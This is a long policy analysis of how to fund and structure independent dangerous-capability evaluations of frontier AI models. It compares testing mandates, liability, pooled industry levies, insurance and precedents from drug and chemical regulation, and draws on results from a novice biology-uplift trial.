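Suppose an equally accurate test cost 1 instead of 5. The developer with 40 to lose would then test voluntarily, because its expected cost would be 1 + 10% × 20 = 3, compared with 4 if it did nothing.

Then the government passes a law that applies only to developers that know their model is dangerous. It requires them to add the safeguards and delay the release, and the delay costs another 20. Testing now has an expected cost of 1 + 10% × 40 = 5, so the developer stops testing. The law would reduce the danger from models known to be dangerous, but it also discourages the developer from finding out whether its model is one of them. A law that required every developer to test would avoid this, because the developer could no longer escape the later duties by staying ignorant.

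Negligence rules can create the same problem. A developer that never tested has a good defence if the court considers only whether it took sensible precautions given what it knew, but not if the court also considers whether it should have tested. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report Shavell's finding that the effect of negligence rules on research depends on such details. Shavell and his colleague Louis Kaplow also identified the opposite risk, that a company may spend more on information than the information is worth to society, because meeting the standard of care frees it from all liability.

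The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, for example, required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtained information that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but it did not require them to test every chemical. In most cases the EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to establish without tests. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the agency to order them.

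Anderljung and colleagues avoid this problem by defining frontier models as those that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not they do. They suggest that regulators might begin by covering models trained with computing power above a very high threshold. A developer knows how much computing power it has used without running a safety test, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant of its model's dangers. But some covered models will turn out to be harmless, and their developers will have paid for tests that found nothing. In the original example this happens nine times out of ten, and testing still costs society much less than the alternatives.

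### What commercial incentives achieve

Companies also make their products safer because customers will pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this incentive for a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by paying for more safety-training data.

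Let n be the amount of safety data the provider collects and k the amount an agency adds for its own use. The agency's cost per unit of output, apart from the access fee, is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of imperfect training, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the agency's particular task.

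The provider benefits from its safety spending only through the access fees it negotiates. If customers pay by subscription, the provider keeps a share φ of each agency's gain, where φ is the provider's bargaining power. With m agencies, and data that costs the agencies λ and the provider λₚ per unit, the provider chooses:

n = (m × φ × ρ × λ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

This formula applies when the agencies are still adding safety data of their own. Removing φ from the formula gives the amount that would maximise the combined profit of the provider and agencies. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider supplies only a quarter of that amount. It supplies less because, like the private producer in Esposito and Zhang's account of benchmarks, it receives only part of the value it creates.

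An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Gains in customers cancel out across the industry, but each agency still pursues them, so agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy's results therefore suggest that competition can increase safety spending, though it can also reduce it by shrinking the profits that the spending protects.

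Tsoy then considers a rule that sets a minimum level of safety for the provider's model. The rule never makes the final products less safe, but a lenient one may not make them safer, because the agencies cut their own spending by an equivalent amount as the provider does more. Total safety rises only once the provider alone does more than the agencies would have chosen. Even below that point, a moderate rule can raise the industry's profits, because one provider can do work that every agency would otherwise have to pay for. A very strict rule raises safety but may make the model unprofitable, and the provider could then leave the market.

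Making the provider liable for accidents does not necessarily increase safety spending. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and nobody's safety spending changes. Adding new liability makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety spending, but it also makes the product less profitable, which reduces output and the value of making the product safer. Safety spending rises if safety data can prevent most of the additional cost, and may fall if it cannot.

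Tsoy's model covers ordinary accidents and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. In it, the businesses that buy an AI system suffer from its failures, so they will pay more for a safer one. Dangerous-capability research concerns harms such as a biological attack, whose victims would mostly be strangers to both the provider and its customers. If the provider underinvests even when its customers bear the harm, it will probably underinvest more when strangers do.

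Second, everyone in the model already knows how the risk of accidents depends on the amount of data, so the model leaves out the purpose of dangerous-capability research, which is to find out whether a danger exists. The results therefore concern paying for known remedies, not how much a company would spend on discovering new hazards. Tsoy also assumes that the businesses are alike, that lacking access to AI does not force a business out of the market, and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Perfect enforcement is an especially strong assumption for a mandate, because a developer knows much more than a regulator about how well it carried out a test.

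### How other industries make companies produce evidence

Governments already make companies research the hazards of many products. Since 1938, a company in the United States has needed evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 it has also needed evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The company, known as the sponsor, pays for the trials and organises them, often through hospitals and contract research firms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plans before human trials begin, can halt a trial, and decides whether to approve the drug. Sponsorship may bias the results, but the rule ensures that the research gets done, because a company cannot sell a new drug without it.

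The European Union applied a similar rule to industrial chemicals in 2007 with a regulation called REACH. Public authorities previously had to assess the roughly 100,000 chemicals already on the market, and they selected only about 140 for priority assessment. REACH made companies responsible instead. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide information on its hazards, with more information required for larger quantities. The company can't legally sell the substance without registering it.

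This history is a serious challenge to relying on public provision alone. European authorities had legal power and scientific staff, but they had to do the work for each chemical before they could act, and companies could keep selling it in the meantime. Under a mandate, delay hurts the company, which loses sales until it produces the data.

REACH also addresses the objection that mandates cause wasteful duplication. In the earlier example, five developers each had to do the same study, and together they spent 50 on what one shared study could provide for 10. REACH requires companies to have the data, but not to generate it separately. Companies that register the same substance must normally submit their main hazard data together. If a test on vertebrate animals already exists, a newcomer must ask to share it and may not repeat it. The companies must make every effort to divide the cost in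 a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If they can't agree, the basic rule is equal shares.

With equal shares, each of the five developers would pay 2 for the study, as in a voluntary club, but none could gain by staying out. If a sixth developer entered the market later, each share would fall to about 1.67, and the newcomer's payment would refund about 0.33 to each of the first five.

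Under American pesticide law, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company that registers a new active ingredient submits safety data to the EPA and can generally stop competitors from relying on it for ten years. When the data isn't under this exclusive protection, a competitor may rely on it, but for fifteen years after the data's submission it must offer to compensate the company. If the two can't agree on a price, either may ask for binding arbitration. Drug law protects the original sponsor mainly by making competitors wait. A generic drug maker can use the sponsor's findings without paying for them once the sponsor's period of exclusivity ends, if it shows that its own product is equivalent.

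All these rules avoid repeated tests, but they have led to many disputes about money. Under REACH, companies have argued over whether the first registrant may charge for administration and for the risk it took, and whether newcomers must pay for studies they don't need. Small companies complained that they couldn't tell what they were paying for. In 2016 the European Commission required companies to itemise the costs, charge newcomers only for the information they need, and provide for refunds when more companies join.

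The American disputes were about the more basic question of whether a competitor that relies on another company's safety data should pay based on the cost of producing the data or the value of entering the market years earlier. The pesticide law doesn't specify which. In a 1983 arbitration between Stauffer Chemical and PPG Industries, the arbitrators awarded Stauffer half of its direct testing costs and a royalty on PPG's sales. Monsanto challenged the law's data-sharing provisions, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution could protect a company's data as property. The Court largely left the system in place because companies that submitted data after 1978 knew the terms, but it said the government might owe compensation for some earlier submissions.

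AI developers would probably have similar arguments. Suppose one pays for a laboratory trial with novices and another wants to rely on it to meet its own legal duty. The first could ask for half the cost, or for a share of what the second gains by releasing its model a year earlier. A law that chose cost-sharing in advance would prevent some of this litigation. It would also reduce the reward for going first, because a developer that waited could obtain the results for a share of the cost without risking a failed study.

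Two companies that sell the same chemical can use the same toxicity test, but two frontier models may have different capabilities, so data-sharing rules would save little on model-specific evaluations. These rules can also let a competitor rely on a study without receiving a copy, which is enough to satisfy a chemicals regulator. But an AI developer that wants to design better safeguards needs to know what the study found, so permission to cite it would save money without spreading much of the knowledge.

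### Can the law compel a thorough test?

The strongest objection to requiring each developer to do its own research is that a law can't make a developer try hard at the tests it has to run. This is a particular problem for AI because testers who spend little time prompting a model, or give it few tools, may conclude that it lacks an ability that a determined user could bring out. Their report can look complete even though the test was weak.

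To see how much this matters, suppose the developer in the ignorance example can now choose between the thorough test, which costs 5 and always detects the danger, and a weak test, which costs 2 and detects it half the time. As before, the developer can lose at most 40, and if it finds a danger, it adds safeguards that cost 20.

| What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer | Expected loss to others | Total |
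|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Weak test | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Thorough test | 7 | 0 | 7 |

If a law requires a test without specifying which one, the developer will choose the weak one, because it saves the developer 2. The weak test still halves the expected loss to others, so in this case a poorly specified mandate is better than none. That advantage could disappear if a clean result led the government or other developers to drop their own precautions.

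Liability makes developers more likely to choose the thorough test. A developer that had to pay for the whole harm would face an expected cost of 18 with the weak test and 7 with the thorough one, and any developer with more than 80 to lose would prefer the thorough test. This is another reason to combine a mandate with liability. But the developers that most need a mandate have little to fear from liability, so they are also the most likely to choose the weak test.

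A regulator that specified the test in detail might not know enough to choose well, which is the problem Shavell identified in 1983. It would also have to keep changing the test as models improved, and developers could train their models to do well on it without making them any safer. Detailed rules work best for routine checks that everyone already understands.

The alternative is to let companies design their own research and have an authority judge whether it is good enough. Experience with drugs and chemicals suggests that the timing of this judgment matters a great deal. When a company registers a chemical under REACH, ECHA first checks that the file is complete. Under the regulation, this check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data, and the company can sell the chemical if the file passes. ECHA later examines the content of only some files, and it has often found important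 information missing. It originally had to examine at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and the EU raised this minimum to 20% in 2020.

Drug companies face a harder test because the FDA evaluates the evidence itself before a drug goes on sale. A sponsor that ran a poor trial may have to run another while it earns nothing from the drug, so it has a commercial reason to ask the agency beforehand what kind of trial would be adequate. The objection to mandates is correct when regulators mainly check whether the paperwork exists, as under REACH, but drug regulation shows that a mandate can produce much more demanding research when experts review it and can keep the product off the market.

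The drug system would be difficult to copy for AI. The FDA can compare a trial with established standards for control groups, sample sizes and statistical analysis, and it usually has months to do it. Dangerous-capability research has few comparable standards, and developers release new models much more often than drug companies release new drugs. A reviewing authority would also need specialists who could recognise a weak test, and it would have to compete for them with the companies whose work it reviewed. Even if developers paid for all the research, somebody else would have to employ the people who decide whether it is good enough.

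## The case for pooled industry funding and assigned private evaluators

Under a pooled levy, developers would pay into a common fund that hires private evaluators. Like a per-firm mandate, the levy would make developers bear the cost of studying the dangers they create. It would also prevent any developer from leaving the others to pay, as can happen in a voluntary club. But developers could not choose who evaluates their models or set the evaluators' pay.

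Supporters of this arrangement worry that an evaluator will be lenient if a developer can hire and replace it. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts have raised concerns about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A later section examines evidence from other industries on how much it matters who chooses the evaluator, including evidence from credit rating agencies and an audit experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

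### How the proposed fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues give the most detailed design. It begins with a law that requires companies to pay in advance and lets the fund pursue those that refuse. Frontier developers would pay first, and businesses that use other companies' AI tools would start paying as the market for evaluation grew.

An oversight body would decide which private organisations qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. A fund administrator within the oversight body would have its own governance, with no role for developers or IVOs. The administrator would collect the fees, assign the evaluations and pay for them. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

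Each company's fee would depend on how much work its models are likely to require, based on how often they change, how much access evaluators need and how complex the assessment is. A sliding scale would keep fees proportionate to company size.

IVOs would then bid for evaluations by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they would need to reach a conclusion. A committee would oversee the awards, and its members would serve fixed terms, disclose conflicts of interest and withdraw from decisions affected by them. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that met requirements for technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. If several IVOs qualified, it would spread the work among them by rotation or competition, taking account of their performance on earlier evaluations. A developer could challenge the choice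 by documenting a conflict of interest or a gap in the IVO's qualifications, but it could not pick a replacement.

The fund would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted the final assessment. To be paid, evaluators would have to be certified, follow their plan, and explain any changes to it. They would earn the same whether the model passed or failed, with no bonus for finding more failures, so the administrator would not need to see the findings to approve payment.

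Kalkar and colleagues divide the money into five accounts:

- Core verification covers the assigned evaluations.
- A protected reserve covers replication, retesting and responses to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
- Shared methods and new entrants covers open, time-limited grants for reusable methods, training, tests of evaluators' skill and better access to information. Anyone could use the results on equal terms.
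- Public reporting covers the publication of findings combined from many evaluations.
- Administration and oversight covers assignments, security, financial audits, appeals and similar tasks.

The account for shared methods is the most important one for research that is a public good. Its grants could pay for question sets, and also for threat models and trials with human participants if the administrator interpreted "reusable methods" broadly. But Kalkar and colleagues do not say how much each account should receive. Model-specific evaluations have deadlines and companies waiting for results, so they could absorb most of the budget unless the law reserved part of it for shared research. Kalkar and colleagues also criticise the current focus on catastrophic risks and want IVOs to assess everyday harms, such as poor accessibility and effects on workers. Research into weapons and cyberattacks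 would have to compete with that work for money.

A fixed price removes the evaluator's reason to please the developer, but it does not give the evaluator a reason to work hard. In the earlier example, a thorough test costs 5 and a weak one costs 2, so an evaluator paid the same for either keeps an extra 3 by running the weak test. Suppose quality reviewers examine one evaluation in five and always recognise a weak test. The evaluator will still gain on average from running weak tests unless it loses more than 15 each time it is caught, because one fifth of 15 is 3. If the reviewers recognise only half of the weak tests they examine, that loss must be more than 30.

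Kalkar and colleagues do propose penalties. The oversight body would review a mix of evaluations: some chosen at random, some with high stakes and some that had drawn credible complaints. It could make an IVO redo poor work at its own expense, suspend its assignments or revoke its status. These penalties work only if future assignments are valuable and the reviewers can tell a weak test from a thorough one. A fund would therefore still need its own expert reviewers, a need that also arises under a per-firm mandate.

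### A voluntary version

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that companies could start without waiting for a law. The proposal draws on Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and the system later expanded to vehicles and medical devices.

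The proposed AI Assessment Fund would ask each leading company for perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That would be an estimated $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. Even $10 million would cover five trials as expensive as Active Site's. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money by expanding its AI Safety Fund, which was initially run by an independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute.

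| | Kalkar and colleagues | Koivula and Tlaie |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Compulsory fee based on workload, with a sliding scale | Voluntary contribution based on capital spending, plus philanthropic money |
| Who runs the fund | An administrator within the oversight body, with separate governance | An independent nonprofit |
| Industry's role | Technical advice on calls for bids, but no role in governance | Input into the fund's administration, alongside civil society |
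| Who selects and pays evaluators | The administrator | The fund |
| Protection against cosy relationships | Rotation or competition among qualified bidders | Rotation after a set period with one company |

The voluntary fund could start sooner, and companies might be more willing to cooperate because they helped found it. But they could also leave it more easily. Koivula and Tlaie argue that tying contributions to investment would make the fund grow with AI development, but capital spending is an imperfect measure of a developer's activity. A developer that rents computing power may own few data centres, so it could owe much less than a rival that builds its own.

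### Where the parts come from

Kalkar and colleagues build their design from existing institutions. They model the compulsory fee largely on the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, to oversee the auditors of public companies. Public companies and securities dealers must pay the fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the PCAOB's budget. However, each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the PCAOB is a precedent for making an industry fund the body that checks evaluators' work, but not for using such a fee to pay the evaluators themselves.

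People who move between the PCAOB and the firms it inspects have also undermined its inspections. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff used them to revise audit files in advance. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct. An AI fund that relied on quality checks would need to keep secret which evaluations it planned to check, even from evaluators' staff who have friends or former colleagues at the fund.

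The user fees that fund the FDA's drug reviews make companies pay without letting them hire the reviewer. But under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals, including review times, with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the data. AI developers often release models months apart, so they would have even more reason to bargain for short evaluations.

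The proposal's second opinions are modelled on skilled-person reviews, the independent reviews that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order. The administrator could ask a panel of other IVOs to examine a disputed finding and pay them from the protected reserve. In Britain the reviewed firm pays for the review directly. The report is normally confidential, and a second opinion that outsiders cannot read does little for them. In 2018 a parliamentary committee published a skilled-person report on the Royal Bank of Scotland's treatment of small businesses after the regulator had declined to release it in full.

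The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, shows how parties with opposing interests can fund research together. The EPA and the motor vehicle industry jointly pay for the institute's work. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. In the late 1990s, industry groups challenged two influential studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute arranged an independent reanalysis, which in 2000 largely confirmed the studies' findings.

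That reanalysis took about three years, but Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI laboratories release a new model about every two months. The institute's method would therefore suit threat models and studies with human participants better than tests of particular models.

None of these four institutions combines compulsory industry fees with a central administrator that assigns private evaluators. The Gujarat experiment came closer, so it is a better guide to whether the design's main feature would work.

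### Insurers and licensed verifiers as funders

An insurer could also collect developers' money and spend some of it on shared research. Insurers pay when accidents happen, so they gain from preventing them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists safety research among the ways insurers can reduce harm, along with inspecting customers, requiring safer practices and charging riskier customers more. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the paper.

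Insurance can also make customers less careful, so Trout asks when insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh this effect. He thinks they could do so for frontier AI, but probably not without government intervention. His proposal has four conditions:

- The law must require developers to carry insurance.
- The requirement should encourage a specialised insurer to form, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own.
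- The insurance should focus on catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude.
- Developers should not be allowed to meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs to the company it insures and covers nobody else.

Trout prefers a single insurer for the few major developers. The earlier study, which costs 10 and is worth 30 to the public, helps explain why. If developers were liable for all the harm from an attack and one insurer covered all five of them in full, the study would save that insurer 30 in expected claims, so it would pay the 10. If five separate insurers each covered one developer, each would save only 6, and none would fund the study alone.

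Limits on the insurance would weaken this incentive. The single insurer would pay for the study only if its policies covered more than a third of the harm. The incentive would also weaken if victims could rarely trace an attack to a particular model, since an insurer has little reason to prevent harm that will never lead to a claim. Trout also acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information, which reduces claims without reducing harm.

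A mutual would be an awkward replacement for an independent fund because developers would own the body that assessed them, which Kalkar and colleagues want to prevent. But each member would share the losses from another member's accident, so it would have a financial reason to want its rivals examined thoroughly. That reason disappears when a finding threatens all the members at once, such as evidence that a widely used safeguard does not work.

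Competing licensed verifiers could also fund research. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in 2023 that governments could license these private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. A verifier might invest in better tests to win a reputation for quality. But competitors could use any new threat model it published, so verifiers would have the same reason as developers to spend too little on shared knowledge. To correct this, a government could require each licensed verifier to contribute to joint research. It would also have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier.

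Trout prefers insurance to such schemes because insurers already exist and governments know how to regulate them, though he does not compare the options in detail. Insurance has little advantage for research that must begin before anyone can estimate the risk, because insurers need some estimate to set a price.

### Support from a company that would pay

Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding in principle. In September 2026 it announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company, and added that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It currently pays Accenture directly, which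 The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* describes as an interim arrangement.

The statement followed a policy framework that the company published in June. Anthropic (2026) recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators can be financially independent of any one developer, and mentions a common industry fund as a possible safeguard. It also suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high, which would prevent companies from choosing a lenient evaluator. A government agency might eventually supplement or replace the private evaluators.

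Anthropic's endorsement is useful evidence that a likely payer does not reject the idea, but it is easy to endorse a fund when there is none to pay into. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour one, because it already spends money on outside evaluation and a compulsory levy would make its competitors do the same.

Other supporters of independent evaluation have asked for less. The Straits Times reports that on the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. Under these conditions, developers would not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment would not depend on what the evaluators find. A developer could meet these conditions and still choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee.

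### Could developers still control the fund?

Keeping developers out of the fund's governance would remove only their most direct means of influence. They could still lobby the legislators who set the fund's powers and fees, and evaluators would still depend on them for access to models. Personal ties would also remain. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, whoever funds the evaluation.

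Some rules would help protect evaluators' independence. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from assessing a company if they or their immediate families held its shares, and would forbid IVOs from selling advice to companies they evaluate. Anthropic suggests a cooling-off period between jobs. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. But every exclusion shrinks an already small pool of evaluators, and a long cooling-off period may lead a talented researcher to join a developer straight away.

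The government could also influence the fund, especially if it wanted domestic developers to succeed. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body might need to be insulated from political changes and could sit outside the government. The PCAOB's history suggests this is difficult in the United States. The board is formally a private nonprofit, but the Supreme Court struck down its members' protections against removal in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), and the SEC can now dismiss them at will.

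Even an honest administrator could make poor choices, and with a single fund those choices would affect the whole industry. If the fund's committee underestimated a threat, the assigned evaluators might all fail to look for it. Foundations and governments would therefore need to keep funding some research outside the pool. They could back evaluators whose ideas the administrator had rejected, though those evaluators would still need access to the models.

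### Small developers and a small number of payers

A flat fee could ruin a small company. Suppose the fund needs $50 million a year from five developers with combined annual revenue of $50 billion, and the smallest has revenue of $100 million. With equal shares, the smallest developer would pay $10 million a year, or 10% of its revenue. If fees were proportional to revenue, it would pay $100,000, or 0.1%.

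Existing fee systems already make allowances for small companies. The PCAOB exempts the smallest public companies from its fee, and the FDA can waive the fee for a small company's first drug application. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

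A small developer's model may be just as dangerous as a large developer's and cost just as much to test. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a company with a powerful model but modest revenue and spending would not have to have it evaluated. It would be safer to exempt such a company from the fee but still send an evaluator, at the larger developers' expense.

This subsidy weakens one argument for making developers pay, which is that they should consider the cost of safety research when deciding what to build. Unlike a fee based on revenue, a fee based on workload rises when a developer builds a model that needs expensive tests, but it is harder on small companies and gives every developer a reason to play down changes that would require another evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues combine the two approaches, using a sliding scale that would soften the burden on small companies and a workload component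 that would preserve some of the incentive to consider safety costs.

Collecting most of the money from large developers creates a further problem, because there are few of them. If five companies paid equal shares and one stopped, the fund would lose 20% of its income. Kalkar and colleagues point to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it cannot take that money back after an unwelcome decision. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

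A compulsory levy is more secure because a developer cannot lawfully stop paying when it dislikes a finding. It would have to persuade legislators to cut the fee, challenge the law in court or move its business elsewhere. Collecting the levy in advance and keeping a reserve would give the fund time to respond. In the example with five equal payers, a reserve equal to one year's budget would cover the loss of one payer for five years. The fund would be less secure if the fee expired periodically, as drug user fees do, because the companies could bargain together over its renewal.

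Public money could reduce this dependence. If taxpayers provided half the budget, as in a joint institution like the Health Effects Institute, losing one of the five developers would cut the fund's income by 10% instead of 20%. But taxpayers would pay part of a cost that Kalkar and colleagues want companies to cover, and the fund would be more exposed to government budget cuts. There is still a good argument for public funding of shared research, since the public receives 30 of the study's total value of 50 in the earlier example.

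## How much of the knowledge can be shared

The case for funding dangerous-capability research collectively depends on how much of the work applies to all AI models. Most research combines shared and model-specific work, and the mix varies between threat models, test methods, studies with human participants and model-specific evaluations.

### What carries over from one model to another

Threat models are the most transferable kind of knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) questions the idea that people without laboratory experience lack the hands-on know-how, or tacit knowledge, to make a biological weapon. It argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. The argument rests on the judgement of scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience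 between them. If it is right, it will still apply after the next AI model comes out, because it concerns the attacker's task rather than any particular model.

A good question set can also serve many users. Hong and colleagues used scores on the Virology Capabilities Test to help choose the models for the Active Site trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work, used the same test to measure how much AI helps novices. Other methods need new work for each model. Testers often have to find the prompts and software tools that bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, and what works on one model may fail on another. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that such methods are harder to make "model neutral".

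Results from model-specific evaluations are the least useful to other developers. Before launching its Beam model, the developer Reflection studied whether Beam gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers novices material help. But the trial had few participants and one significant outlier, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even a precise result would have been of little use to other developers, because the trial compared an unreleased version of one model with a single competitor. The scoring system is easier to reuse, because another developer could score its own model's plans against the same list of 14 things a plan would need in order to work in a laboratory, which outside experts helped draw up.

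### What lasts from the Active Site trial

Studies with human participants produce both lasting and short-lived knowledge, as the Active Site trial shows. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to an AI group of 77 and an internet group of 76. Everyone first had four hours of training in using LLMs. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

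Three of the five tasks were the core steps in building a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. The participants worked with a harmless virus. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the result does not show that AI made novices perform worse. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so it also does not show that AI made no difference.

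They then combined the data from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the model considered it 95% likely that the true effect lay between cutting the success rate by about a quarter and multiplying it by 2.62. Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been with more successes. But the AI group did tend to get further, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

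The trial's funders paid for a finding about AI in general. Participants could switch between the three companies' models, so none of the companies can treat the 5.2% as a measurement of its own models. To measure each model separately, researchers would need a group for each. Five developers running their own trials would need ten groups, five with AI and five without. A joint trial could compare all five AI groups with the same internet group, so it would need six groups and 40% fewer participants.

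Researchers can reuse the trial's tasks, scoring rules and analysis code with later models. They can also plan better because they now know how rarely novices complete these tasks without AI. The original plan called for about 75 people per group, but by a similar calculation, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate without AI would take roughly 350. Unless its designers chose easier tasks or gave people more time, a repeat could therefore cost far more, which strengthens the case for sharing the expense.

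The AI group's results will become outdated sooner, and Hong and colleagues caution against using them to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

How far the results apply to newer models depends on why AI helped so little. If novices failed because written advice cannot teach them to handle cells, better models might not change much. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, which is some evidence for this explanation. But if the advice was wrong, a more accurate model could produce a different result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. In the paper's example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and a 2026 model recommends the right ones. A developer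 that cited the trial as evidence that its 2026 model was safe would be relying on a result that may partly reflect errors newer models no longer make.

Cheaper tests cannot fully replace laboratory studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, but a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a developer assessing laboratory risks should not rely on shared question sets alone.

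The trial was also useful to people with no model to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Seeing the other forecasts may explain some of the convergence. The forecasters also predicted that a future trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This prediction gives governments some idea in advance of how to interpret a worse result.

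METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. Developers would then release some models before the next trial could assess them. METR thinks that may be tolerable if the developer can tighten its safeguards later and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download before it has been assessed would not be safe, because the developer could not take it back.

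### How the split changes the savings

Suppose five developers each need a test method and one test of their own model using that method. The method costs 10 and each test costs 3. If every developer pays for both, the total is 5 × (10 + 3) = 65. If they share one method, the total falls to 10 + 5 × 3 = 25.

Now suppose the method costs 3 and each test costs 10. Separate work still costs 65, but sharing the method reduces the total only to 3 + 5 × 10 = 53. In general, n developers who share a method that costs M save (n − 1) × M. More expensive tests don't change the amount saved, but they make it a smaller proportion of the total.

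Developers also release more than one model. The table adds a case in which each developer uses the same method to test six models a year, and another in which the method wears out and has to be replaced three times a year.

| Case | Separate methods | Shared methods | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method costs 10, test costs 3, one model each | 65 | 25 | 62% |
| Method costs 3, test costs 10, one model each | 65 | 53 | 18% |
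| Method costs 10, test costs 3, six models each | 140 | 100 | 29% |
| The same, with four successive methods | 290 | 130 | 55% |

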